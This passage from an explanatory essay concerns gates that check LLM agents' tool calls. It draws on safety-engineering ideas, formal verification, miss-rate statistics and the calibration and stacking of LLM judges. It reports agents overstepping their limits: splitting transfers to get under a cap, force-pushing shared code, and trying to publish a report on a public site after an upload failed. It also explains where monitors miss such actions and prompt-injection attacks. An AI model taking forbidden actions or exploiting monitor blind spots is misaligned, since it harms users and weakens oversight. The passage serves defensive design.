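| Second $350 | allowed | 350 + 350 = 700, refused |
| $150 instead of the second $350 | allowed | 350 + 150 = 500, allowed |

Under the per-call limit, the shop pays out $700 in two payments. The gate has missed no violation, because neither payment exceeds the limit. The cumulative rule requires the gate to keep a running total for each order, much as Ray's assistant does for each recipient and day.

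Software can find some mistakes in a specification before anyone uses it. Ray proves that a program can always determine whether a set of rules forbids anything, if the rules are of a restricted kind that includes spending caps, quotas and "log in before access". No program can do this for every specification in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Even where the analysis is possible, it wouldn't find the gap in the refund rule, because that rule forbids some actions but not all the ones it should.

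The last condition is that the gate fails closed, meaning that it refuses the action if an error occurs. Catching crashes is not enough to ensure this. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order has *not* already been refunded, and the refund record is missing. A careless program might treat "already refunded" as false, and the "not" would then turn that into permission. LeanGuard avoids this by keeping errors separate from false statements. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls, some of them probably harmless, because it could not work out what they would do. Almost half of the calls were general shell commands.

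### LeanGuard's proof and results

The induction takes for granted that the gate's program applies the rules correctly. Sankar and colleagues prove this for LeanGuard, which they wrote in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. A specification in LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. Permits say which actions the agent may take at all, requirements add conditions such as "the customer owns this order", and prohibitions rule actions out. The gate allows a call exactly when

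- at least one permit applies,
- every relevant requirement holds,
- no prohibition applies, and
- no part of the check produces an error.

Rules can refer to the history in three ways: something was true at the previous relevant event, it was true at least once before, or it has been true ever since some earlier event. All three depend only on past events, so the gate can evaluate them before the action takes effect. A rule can also be limited to a time window or to events about one order, so that reading one customer's order doesn't count as reading another's.

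Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of these rules separately from the program that applies them, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They prove that, for every specification and context, the program returns "allow" only if the call satisfies the specification under this definition. Lean checks the proof when a developer builds the specification, so the gate doesn't need a new proof for each call.

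The theorem does not show that the formal rules match the original plain-English rules. For the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, an LLM-based tool drafted the formal rules and people corrected them. The final 45 rules take up 583 lines and cover only requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce.

At least 33 forbidden calls took effect without the gate, and none did with it. As Sankar and colleagues acknowledge, the zero follows from the design, because the gate passes on only the calls it allows. The experiment confirms that the software behaved as designed and shows how much the gate reduced task completion.

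| Set-up | Tasks completed | Episodes flagged by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| Gate, refusal without a reason | 68.9% | 5.6% |
| Gate, refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 6.5% |

The loss of 3.8 percentage points with bare refusals is statistically significant, but the loss of 1.8 points with explanations is not. The judge checked for violations of all the benchmark's written rules, including those LeanGuard does not cover, and still flagged some episodes with the gate running. In the flagged episodes from the runs with explanations, Sankar and colleagues found requirements missing from the formal rules, false records of customer consent, and mistakes by the judge.

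The read-only rules in the DTap tests reduced completion of harmless tasks much more. They cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but they also cut completion of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the harmless tasks rarely required changes to records, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. How much harmless work a gate prevents thus depends heavily on whether its specification permits the actions that work requires.

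### When blocking raises task success

A gate can also help an agent complete its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's rules forbid. In 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking sees no error, and the task may no longer be recoverable. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent can try something else.

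Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each a short program that compares a proposed change with the database. The gates covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records that the agent had not yet read. The share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repetition with new random seeds and three times as many trials. The agent also became more consistent: its estimated chance of succeeding in all five trials of a task rose from 8% to 26%.

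Most of the improvement came from the tasks in which a gate blocked an action. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

The larger GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. The plausible range for the gain is from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. They also wrote the gates for the same tasks they used to test them. Each refusal included a reason, so some of the benefit may come from the explanation rather than the blocking itself.

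The individual gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues checked each gate's refusals against the benchmark's correct solutions, and included a fifth gate that they had left out of the main tests. The cancellation gate refused 161 calls, all correctly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate applied its rule just as consistently, but the rule was wrong, and 40 of its 42 refusals were false blocks.

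All of these gates are fail-open. If one crashes, the call goes ahead, so the guarantee holds only while the gates run without errors. Reddy and colleagues chose this design so that software faults would not cause false blocks.

Gates did not help with the retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. On eight of these tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted. LeanGuard with explanations also reduced success in retail, by 7.9 points, but raised it slightly in the other two domains. Part of the retail loss may come from LeanGuard's rule that the agent can modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's rule.

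## The chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds

Most real gates miss some violations, either because they do not always meet the conditions for a perfect gate or because they must check something no database records, such as whether a customer really agreed. The miss probability m is then above zero, so the attempt probability p matters again.

An invalid action takes effect at a given step only if the model proposes it and the gate lets it through. The chance of both is

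P(attempt) × P(miss, given an attempt) = pm.

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds even if the model and the gate tend to fail together. If every executed violation counts as harm, pm is the chance of harm per step.

Suppose the gate blocks what it catches and the run continues. If the steps are independent and p and m stay constant, the earlier formula for attempts over a whole run applies with pm in place of p. The chance of harm within n steps is

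1 − (1 − pm)^n.

If an agent attempts an invalid action on 2% of steps (p = 0.02) and the interlock misses 5% of those attempts (m = 0.05), the chance of an executed violation on any given step is pm = 0.001. The chance of at least one executed violation is then about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. The expected number over n steps is npm, or one per 1,000 steps.

The table gives the chance of harm within 100 steps for other values.

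| Attempt probability p | m = 0 | m = 0.01 | m = 0.05 | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 2% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.2% | 1% | 18% |

A perfect gate reduces the chance of harm to zero, however often the model attempts a violation. With an imperfect gate, the chance of harm depends equally on p, the chance that the model attempts a violation at a given step, and m, the chance that the gate misses an attempt. While the chance of harm is small, halving either p or m roughly halves it. If an attacker can make the model attempt a violation at every step, p is 1, and a gate that misses 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of letting at least one through in 100 steps.

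Ray's preprint derives the same formula and notes that it does not cover a gate whose decisions change what the agent proposes later. Ray ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated runs and 5 only in the gated ones. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes later behaviour, but some may reflect chance differences between runs. An estimate of p made without a gate may therefore be wrong once a gate is added.

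### Demand rate and failure on demand

Engineers in the chemical industry use the same product. A plant has a control system for normal operation and a separate protection system that steps in when, say, the pressure gets too high. Each occasion on which the protection system has to act is a demand. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, a paper by a reliability specialist at the consultancy ABB, gives the formula

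hazardous event frequency = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand.

The demand rate corresponds to p, but is measured per year instead of per step, and the probability of failure on demand corresponds to m. In King's example, a demand occurs once in ten years and the protection fails on 2% of demands, so a hazardous event occurs once in 500 years.

The demand rate can be calculated from an error probability. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, estimates that operators at a fuel depot connect the wrong tank once in 200 fillings. At 50 fillings a year, this gives 0.25 demands a year, just as np gives the expected number of attempts in n steps.

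A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, start with the highest tolerable frequency of hazardous events and choose a protection system that keeps the actual frequency below it. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of harm over 1,000 steps, and the model attempts an invalid action on 2% of steps (p = 0.02). The gate's miss rate, m, can then be at most about 0.0005, or one miss in 2,000 attempts. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts protection systems into four levels. The lowest requires a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third requires one between 0.0001 and 0.001. Judged by the number alone, a gate with an m of 0.05 would reach the lowest level, but this developer needs the third.

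The UK's Health and Safety Executive warns that when an ordinary control system fails, the protection system behind it may have to act more often. It therefore expects designers to consider those failures even when the control system has no safety function. By the same reasoning, a developer who installs a gate still has a reason to reduce p.

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability that the protection fails overestimates hazardous events when demands are frequent and the protection fails by breaking. King gives the example of a protection system that breaks once in 25 years and is tested once a year. At 100 demands a year, the formula predicts two hazardous events a year, which is impossible if each event leads to a repair. A broken system stays broken until someone repairs it, so its failures on successive demands are not independent. As demands become more frequent, the frequency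 of hazardous events levels off at the rate at which the protection breaks.

HSE counts anything above one demand a year as high demand, and an agent with a p of 0.02 makes an attempt every 50 steps on average. If a fail-open gate crashes, the next attempt will probably follow soon, so halving p delays the harm only slightly. If nobody notices the crash, every later attempt gets through too. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of failure on demand rises over time because undetected faults accumulate. A gate likewise needs fresh tests after its tools, data or rules change.

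### Why m depends on the model

The value of m depends on which violations the model attempts, as well as on the gate. Suppose 90% of an agent's attempts are obvious, such as a $700 refund in one payment, and the gate catches them all. The other 10% are subtle, and the gate misses half of them, so m is 0.05. If the developer then improves the prompt and the obvious attempts disappear, p falls from 0.02 to 0.002. But only subtle attempts remain, so m rises to 0.5, pm is still 0.001, and the agent does as much harm as before.

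Anthropic's figures for auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, show how much the choice of attempts can matter. In this mode, a second language model checks the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the first two results in the table, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the other two.

| Attempts tested | Missed |
|---|---|
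| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in coding sessions | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research | 7% |

Anthropic changed the gate over time, so not all of the variation comes from the attempts. But the first two rows describe the same version, which had a miss rate three times as high on real actions as on synthetic ones. For an agent with a p of 0.02, that difference would raise the chance of harm over 100 steps from 11% to 29%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the gate's weaknesses.

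The 17% is the most relevant figure but also the least precise. It is 9 misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the sample is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record and label it. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The gate may also be worse at catching those.

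### When the model and the gate fail together

Multiplying the average p by the average m gives the wrong answer if p and m rise and fall together. For example, 10% of an agent's steps might involve ambiguous instructions, which make both the model and the gate more likely to err.

| Situation | Share of steps | p | m | pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
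| Ambiguous instructions | 10% | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.0451 |
| Average over all steps | 100% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0046 |

The product of the average p and the average m is 0.001, but the true chance of harm per step is 0.0046. Over 100 steps, that raises the chance of harm from 10% to 37%. In general,

average of pm = (average p) × (average m) + covariance of p and m,

where the covariance is positive if the gate tends to be weak in the situations where the model is likely to attempt a violation. It is negative if the gate is strongest there, and the simple product then overstates the harm.

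The developer can avoid this error by measuring m on the model's actual attempts. In the example, most attempts come from ambiguous situations, and the gate misses 23% of all attempts. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.23 gives the correct 0.0046.

Auto mode seems to have this problem. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the gate had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The user's vague wording may well have caused both the agent's error and the gate's.

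In a mechanical example from Chambers, a fuel tank's high-level alarm takes its reading from the same automatic gauge that operators use to decide when to stop filling. If the gauge sticks at a low level, the operators keep filling and the alarm stays silent. The alarm may work well against other mistakes, but its m for this one is practically 1. A second sensor with its own trip system solves the problem. HSE similarly recommends that protection systems use different technology, manufacturers or software, and share power supplies or maintenance procedures only with good reason.

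This is a reason for a gate on an LLM agent to use facts from outside the model's context, such as the shop's payment records. A second language model that reads the same conversation is more likely to share the agent's mistakes, especially if the same developer made both.

### The fuses on the Therac-20

People often cite the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, as a warning against removing interlocks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the manufacturer, AECL, relied much more on software for the Therac-25. According to the usual account, the Therac-20's interlocks had masked a software fault that both machines shared.

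Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, largely confirm this. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25. In Tyler, Texas, a patient died three weeks after an operator selected X-rays by mistake, quickly corrected the entry to electrons, and turned on the beam. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not register corrections made during most of that time.

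After the accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation-therapy center in Chicago, looked for the same fault in the center's Therac-20. Since the center acquired the machine, its fuses and breakers had tripped as often as three times a week when new students were practising on it, and then not at all for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug and blew the fuses. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was in danger.

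The interlocks hid the software bug, but the fuses blew in plain view, and someone could have traced them to the software before anyone was hurt. The shared bug explains the accidents in Tyler but may not explain the others. Investigators could not reproduce the conditions behind a 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, and Leveson and Turner put more weight on poor engineering practices and reliance on software for safety than on any single bug.

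For inexperienced users of the Therac-20, p was never small, but m was practically zero for this fault. The Therac-25 had the same fault but no longer had the independent check. Decades later, Leveson observed in a follow-up, *The Therac-25*, that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them, so one fault can more easily disable both.

### An experiment that counts attempts

An experiment on simulated bank transfers tried to measure attempts and executed violations separately. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, a conference paper, gave agents a limit of $1,000 per transfer and also forbade them to split a larger payment to get around it. They tested each prompt in three set-ups:

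- The model had no tools and could only answer in text.
- The model had a transfer tool, and the software blocked forbidden transfers.
- The model had the same tool, and the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them go through.

Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both at a temperature of 0. Besides ordinary requests, they wrote prompts that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic first, claimed administrative authority, or described an emergency. None of the prompts was an attack. The table shows the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or made a forbidden transfer.

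| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic required | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules. Mistral 7B gave one in up to 18% of runs, depending on the type of prompt, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. So a model that correctly refuses in conversation can have a high p once it has tools. But a model without tools cannot make a transfer at all, so the paper's comparison of 0% forbidden transfers without tools and up to 85% with them is less informative than it looks.

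Yu and colleagues report that, on the prompts that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, and carried one out in 41% of cases when the software permitted them. They conclude that enforcement stopped nearly half of the unsafe actions.

The figures 41 and 82 come from separate runs, so dividing one by the other does not show that half of all attempts succeed. By design, m was 0 in the runs with blocking and 1 in the runs without it, so neither set included a gate that catches only some attempts. At most, the figures are estimates of how often the model attempts a violation under two different conditions. They also count cases, each of which can contain several attempts.

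In one of the paper's examples, the model did behave differently in the two set-ups. Asked to transfer $2,000, it proposed the full amount when the software would block it, and two transfers of $1,000 when the software would let them through. With the same prompt and a temperature of 0, the first proposal should have been the same in both, because the software had not yet blocked or allowed anything. Either the contexts differed slightly or the model's output varied for some other reason.

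The sample sizes also conflict. The paper reports 1,500 runs in total and 50 for each combination of model, prompt type and set-up, which is consistent. But it gives a sample of 100 for the comparison of 82% with 41%. A result of 41% is impossible in 50 runs, because each run counts for two percentage points. Both percentages would fit if the model attempted a violation in 41 of 50 runs in each set-up and the paper pooled the results. There would then be attempts in 82 of the 100 runs, and violations would have gone through in 41 of the 100 because the software permitted them. The model would have behaved the same way in both set-ups, and the gap would be an artefact of pooling. The paper doesn't give the raw counts needed to check this.

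Both models are also old and weak by 2026 standards, and Yu and colleagues chose prompts to strain them, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would attempt a forbidden transfer in ordinary use. The tests by Palumbo and colleagues are a better guide. In those tests, three much stronger models attempted forbidden calls in about one trial in ten.

### Estimating p and m

A developer can estimate p by dividing the number of attempts by the number of steps. A gate's log provides an easy count of attempts, but it includes only those the gate caught. Suppose an agent with p = 0.02 runs for 10,000 steps behind a gate with m = 0.05. It makes about 200 attempts, of which the gate blocks about 190 and misses about 10. Dividing 190 by 10,000 gives 0.019, which is slightly too low. Dividing that result by 1 − m gives the correct 0.02, and this correction is larger for gates that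 miss more attempts.

Estimating m is harder because the misses are hidden among the thousands of actions that the gate allowed. A random sample of 500 of those would contain only about 0.5 misses on average. A more efficient method is to let the model work without the gate on simulated tools and have people label the invalid proposals. The developer then runs each of these through the gate and counts how many it allows. The labels can't come from the gate, because its misses would then be labeled valid.

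Often the count is zero, which does not mean that the probability is zero. If the true probability is x, the chance of seeing no event in N independent trials is (1 − x)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for x gives approximately

x = 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After N independent trials without an event, 3/N is an upper bound on the probability with 95% confidence.

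| Attempts tested without a miss | Upper bound on m | Steps needed if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 300,000 |

The last column shows how long it takes to collect that many real attempts. The better the model behaves, the longer it takes. With a p of 0.0001, the agent would need about three million steps to produce 300 attempts.

A developer can also apply the rule to pm directly by counting steps without harm. After 3,000 such steps, the upper bound on pm is 0.001. If pm equals that bound, the chance of harm in the next 1,000 steps is still 63%.

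The trials have to be independent, and in tests of agents they often aren't. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, tested three Claude models in auto mode for Anthropic, using 72 scenarios in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. If all 720 are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. If the ten repetitions of a scenario always turn out the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound is about 4%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between.

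This test also provides very little information about m. Without auto mode, attacks on the same company's latest models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average, or less than one success per 720 attempts. The models rarely did what the attacker wanted, so the gate had almost nothing to catch. A low pm can come from a good gate or from a model that rarely follows the attacker, and a test that records only the final outcome can't separate the two.

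AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 gave a probability of 10^−11 for the computer selecting the wrong energy, without data or any other justification, and left out software errors altogether. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, by which he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no faults had occurred in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the fault rate of about one in 900 hours.

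### Blocked attempts as near misses

HSE expects a protection system to indicate that a demand has occurred, as well as that the system has responded. For a gate, this means logging every blocked attempt as a near miss. In the example with 10,000 steps, the gate blocks 19 attempts for each one it misses. If a new version of the model triples p, the developer can see the increase in the log after a few hundred steps, long before there are enough harmful actions to show a trend.

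The log has to include the total number of steps as well as the number of refusals, and somebody has to check which refusals were correct. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contain a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the gate is useful, but some of these refusals may be false blocks. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the gate refused 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 10,000 steps would produce about 40 false blocks. The 190 correct blocks would outnumber them, but if p were 0.001, there would be fewer than 10 correct blocks and most refusals would be mistakes.

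Individual entries can also reveal a cause that someone can fix. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the gate blocked it. The block shows that the gate works, but a developer who also looks into why Claude made the attempt can repair the upload, so that the next agent has no reason to look for another way to share the file.

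## Gates that rely on a fallible judge

A gate can check a $500 limit by comparing two numbers, but it can't check the rule "send no personal data" that way. A card number has a recognizable format, but "The tenant in flat 3 has just come out of hospital" is also personal data, and no format or database field identifies it as such. To apply the rule, the gate needs a judge, which is a classifier or language model that estimates whether an action is a violation.

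If the judge can be wrong, the induction proof for a perfect gate fails at its second step, because the executed actions stay compliant only if every check is correct. The developer no longer has a guarantee that covers every possible proposal, only a miss probability m above zero and a rate of false blocks. Both depend on which actions the agent proposes.

A developer can limit how much of the specification depends on the judge. For Ray's email assistant, ordinary code can check whether a recipient is on the approved list, so the judge only has to read emails to unlisted recipients. The developer could also block every email to an unlisted recipient. That needs no judge and brings m back to zero, but it also blocks the harmless ones.

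### Misses against false blocks

A judge usually gives each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks.

Ray's single-author preprint includes a simulated judge whose scores follow one bell curve for permitted actions, with a mean of 0, and another for violations, with a mean of 2.5. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what this judge would do at three thresholds. The last two columns are for a hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 steps and attempts an invalid action on 2% of them, which gives 20 invalid attempts and 980 permitted actions.

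| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 31% | 0.5 | 302 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% | 2.1 | 104 |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2.3% | 6.2 | 22 |

At the middle threshold the two error rates are equal, but the gate blocks about 18 violations and 104 permitted actions. Most of its refusals are mistakes because permitted actions are far more common than violations.

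The pairs of error rates at all possible thresholds form the ROC curve. People often summarize it by the area under it, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted action. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. The simulated judge has an AUC of 0.96. Ray advises against relying on AUC alone, since judges with nearly the same AUC can have considerably different error rates at the thresholds a developer would use.

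### The best possible curve

Any fixed set of information about an action determines a best possible curve. Suppose a judge can distinguish only three kinds of email.

| The email contains | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a card number | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| a name and address | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| neither | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

The best rule blocks the kinds of email with the highest ratio first, because blocking them causes the fewest false blocks per violation caught. Blocking only emails with card numbers gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 1%. Also blocking emails with names and addresses lowers the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-block rate to 10%. To get a miss rate of 25%, the gate can block all emails of the first kind and each email of the second kind with probability 1/2, which gives a false-block rate of 5.5%. Any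 other rule with the same miss rate would have to block emails with a lower ratio in place of some of these, so it can't have a lower false-block rate.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. Ray applies it to gates and concludes that no rule, combination of judges or wrapper using the same information can do better than this curve. Once a gate is on the curve, its developer can reduce misses only by accepting more false blocks, and vice versa. Doing better requires new information, such as who asked for the action.

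New information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a real judge may fail to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases that had the same proposed call and the same instruction wording. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has no authority. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance. When also given the instruction's source, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized case the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model gave both cases the same score in 108 pairs, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did so in all 123.

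### A certificate for the miss rate

For developers who accept some misses but want to limit them, Ray adapts a statistical method called conformal risk control. It is meant to keep the chance that an episode (one run of the agent) contains an executed violation below a chosen level δ. If an episode has at most H steps, the method holds the miss rate at each step to δ/H. Even if the steps aren't independent, the chance of at least one miss in the episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so it is at most H × δ/H = δ.

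To set the threshold, the developer collects n examples of violations and has the judge score them. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × δ/H rounded down. If k is 0, the gate has to block everything.

If δ = 0.05 and H = 100, the miss target is 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per step, and k reaches 1 only when n + 1 is at least 2,000. The developer therefore needs at least 1,999 examples of violations. With fewer, the method can only certify blocking every action.

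With k = 1, the gate misses a new violation only if it scores lower than all n examples. If the new violation comes from the same population as the examples, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1). With 1,999 examples, the limit is 1 in 2,000. The rule of three requires about 6,000 attempts without a miss for the same limit, because it gives 95% confidence in one particular gate. Ray's limit is an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can produce a gate that misses more.

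The simulated judge with an AUC of 0.96 would have to block about 79% of permitted actions to reach a miss rate of 0.0005, no matter how many examples the developer had.

The target is this strict partly because the calculation treats every step as if the model were certain to attempt a violation. If the developer could be sure that p never exceeds 0.02, a 100-step episode would contain at most two attempts on average. A miss rate of 0.025 would then be enough. That rate requires only 39 examples, and the simulated judge could meet it while blocking about 29% of permitted actions. But the certificate would depend on the model's behaviour as well as the gate's.

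Ray's certificate also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the violations used for calibration and those the agent attempts in deployment are statistically interchangeable. This is hard to ensure. An agent that attempts a violation on 2% of its steps (p = 0.02) takes about 100,000 steps to produce 2,000 real attempts, and someone has to label them. Synthetic examples are easier to obtain but may be easier to catch, as they were for Claude Code's auto mode. A new model or prompt may also change which violations the agent attempts. The certificate no longer holds if someone deliberately manipulates what the judge reads.

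Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing δ by H. For each recorded episode, the developer takes the lowest score among its violations, then sets the threshold from these episode scores in the same way. With δ = 0.05, 19 episodes are enough, whatever their length. An episode without a violation is given an infinite score, so the threshold reflects a low p. If only 4 of 100 recorded episodes contain a violation, the gate can meet the 5% target without blocking anything.

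This requires whole episodes to be exchangeable, including their tasks, lengths and the way one step leads to the next. Episodes recorded without a gate may not meet this condition if agents behave differently after a block.

### The test on 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges, including open and commercial language models and dedicated safety classifiers, on 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. The 97 permitted items were ordinary user tasks, and the 35 violations were attackers' goals. The judges' AUCs ranged from .660 to .858. Larger models were not consistently better, and no judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUC of .813, though the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences.

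Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 500 random splits. The target applied to a single action (H = 1), which is far easier to protect than an episode of 100 steps. Even so, at δ = .05 the method blocked everything for every judge, because it needs at least 19 violations to calibrate at that level and half of the 35 available is only 17 or 18.

At δ = .10, the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half, so one violation that looks harmless can lower it a lot. Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations at this setting but blocked 78% of permitted items. At δ = .20 it missed 13.8%, but the margin of error reached 26.4%, so the test couldn't confirm that the model met the target.

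The judges were shown instruction strings, not tool calls, and saw none of the conversation or tool results that would normally come before a call. Some of the attackers' goals look harmless without that context. Judges from seven companies agreed with one another more than with the labels, which suggests the labels and the judges were partly measuring different things. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how well these judges would do in a real gate.

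Some judges did much better on a separate set of 60 tool calls. At δ = .10, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of permitted calls. The 3-billion model missed a similar share of violations, 6.9%, but blocked 58% of permitted calls. The 0.5-billion model could meet the target only by blocking everything. At δ = .05, every judge here had to block everything, again because there were too few violations to calibrate on.

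### Stacking several gates

A developer might add a second judge to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 5% of attempts, it is tempting to multiply and expect that both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. This is correct only if their misses are independent. The chain rule of probability gives a formula that always holds:

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed) × …

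The earlier gate misses 5% of attempts because it catches all the obvious ones but only half of the subtle ones, which make up 10% of the total. If the developer adds a second judge with the same error rates, and the two err independently on subtle attempts, the second misses half of what the first misses, because all of those attempts are subtle. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of attempts, ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates (0.05 × 0.05).

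The last column below applies the earlier formula for harm over many steps, with p = 0.02.

| Gates | Attempts missed | Chance of harm in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 10% |
| Two judges, independent misses | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Two judges, subtle attempts as above | 2.5% | 5% |
| Two judges that always miss the same attempts | 5% | 10% |

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule to a different kind of stack. Its three layers check whether a plan follows the user's intent and the rules, whether current conditions are suitable, and whether each movement of a robot is safe. All three must succeed. In an illustrative example, the chain rule gives a success probability of 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 86%, where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier layers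 succeeded. Multiplying the layers' separate success rates gives only 79%.

In that design, a single failure makes the system unsafe, so it is better if failures happen on the same occasions. When several gates check the same rule, overlapping failures make the system less safe, because harm occurs only if every gate misses the same violation. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that layers built on the same language model may all fail at once. Using different models helps only partly, because their training data overlap.

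The available evidence suggests that judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found positively correlated errors between the LLM judges it tested as gates for agent actions. It also describes an earlier study of seven safeguards, which found positive correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all 15 measurable pairs. Much of the correlation disappeared when that study grouped the cases by difficulty, which matches the example of obvious and subtle attempts.

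A developer can measure the overlap by running the second judge on the attempts that the first one missed. This takes a lot of data, because if the first judge misses 5% of 300 labeled attempts, only about 15 are left for testing the second.

Stacking gates can also add false blocks when one refusal is enough to block an action. Two gates that each refuse 5% of permitted actions will together refuse between 5% (if they refuse the same ones) and 10% (if their refusals never overlap). Correlated mistakes therefore keep false blocks down, while a second judge that makes different mistakes from the first catches more violations but also blocks more harmless work.

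Even this calculation can be too optimistic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined seven chatbot safeguards, which block harmful prompts and answers, not tool calls. Based on the prompts each safeguard refused on its own, a stack of all seven should have refused 60% of harmless prompts. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%. The actual stack refused 83%, because the safeguards affected one another once combined. On a separate set of harmless prompts, it refused 99.5%.

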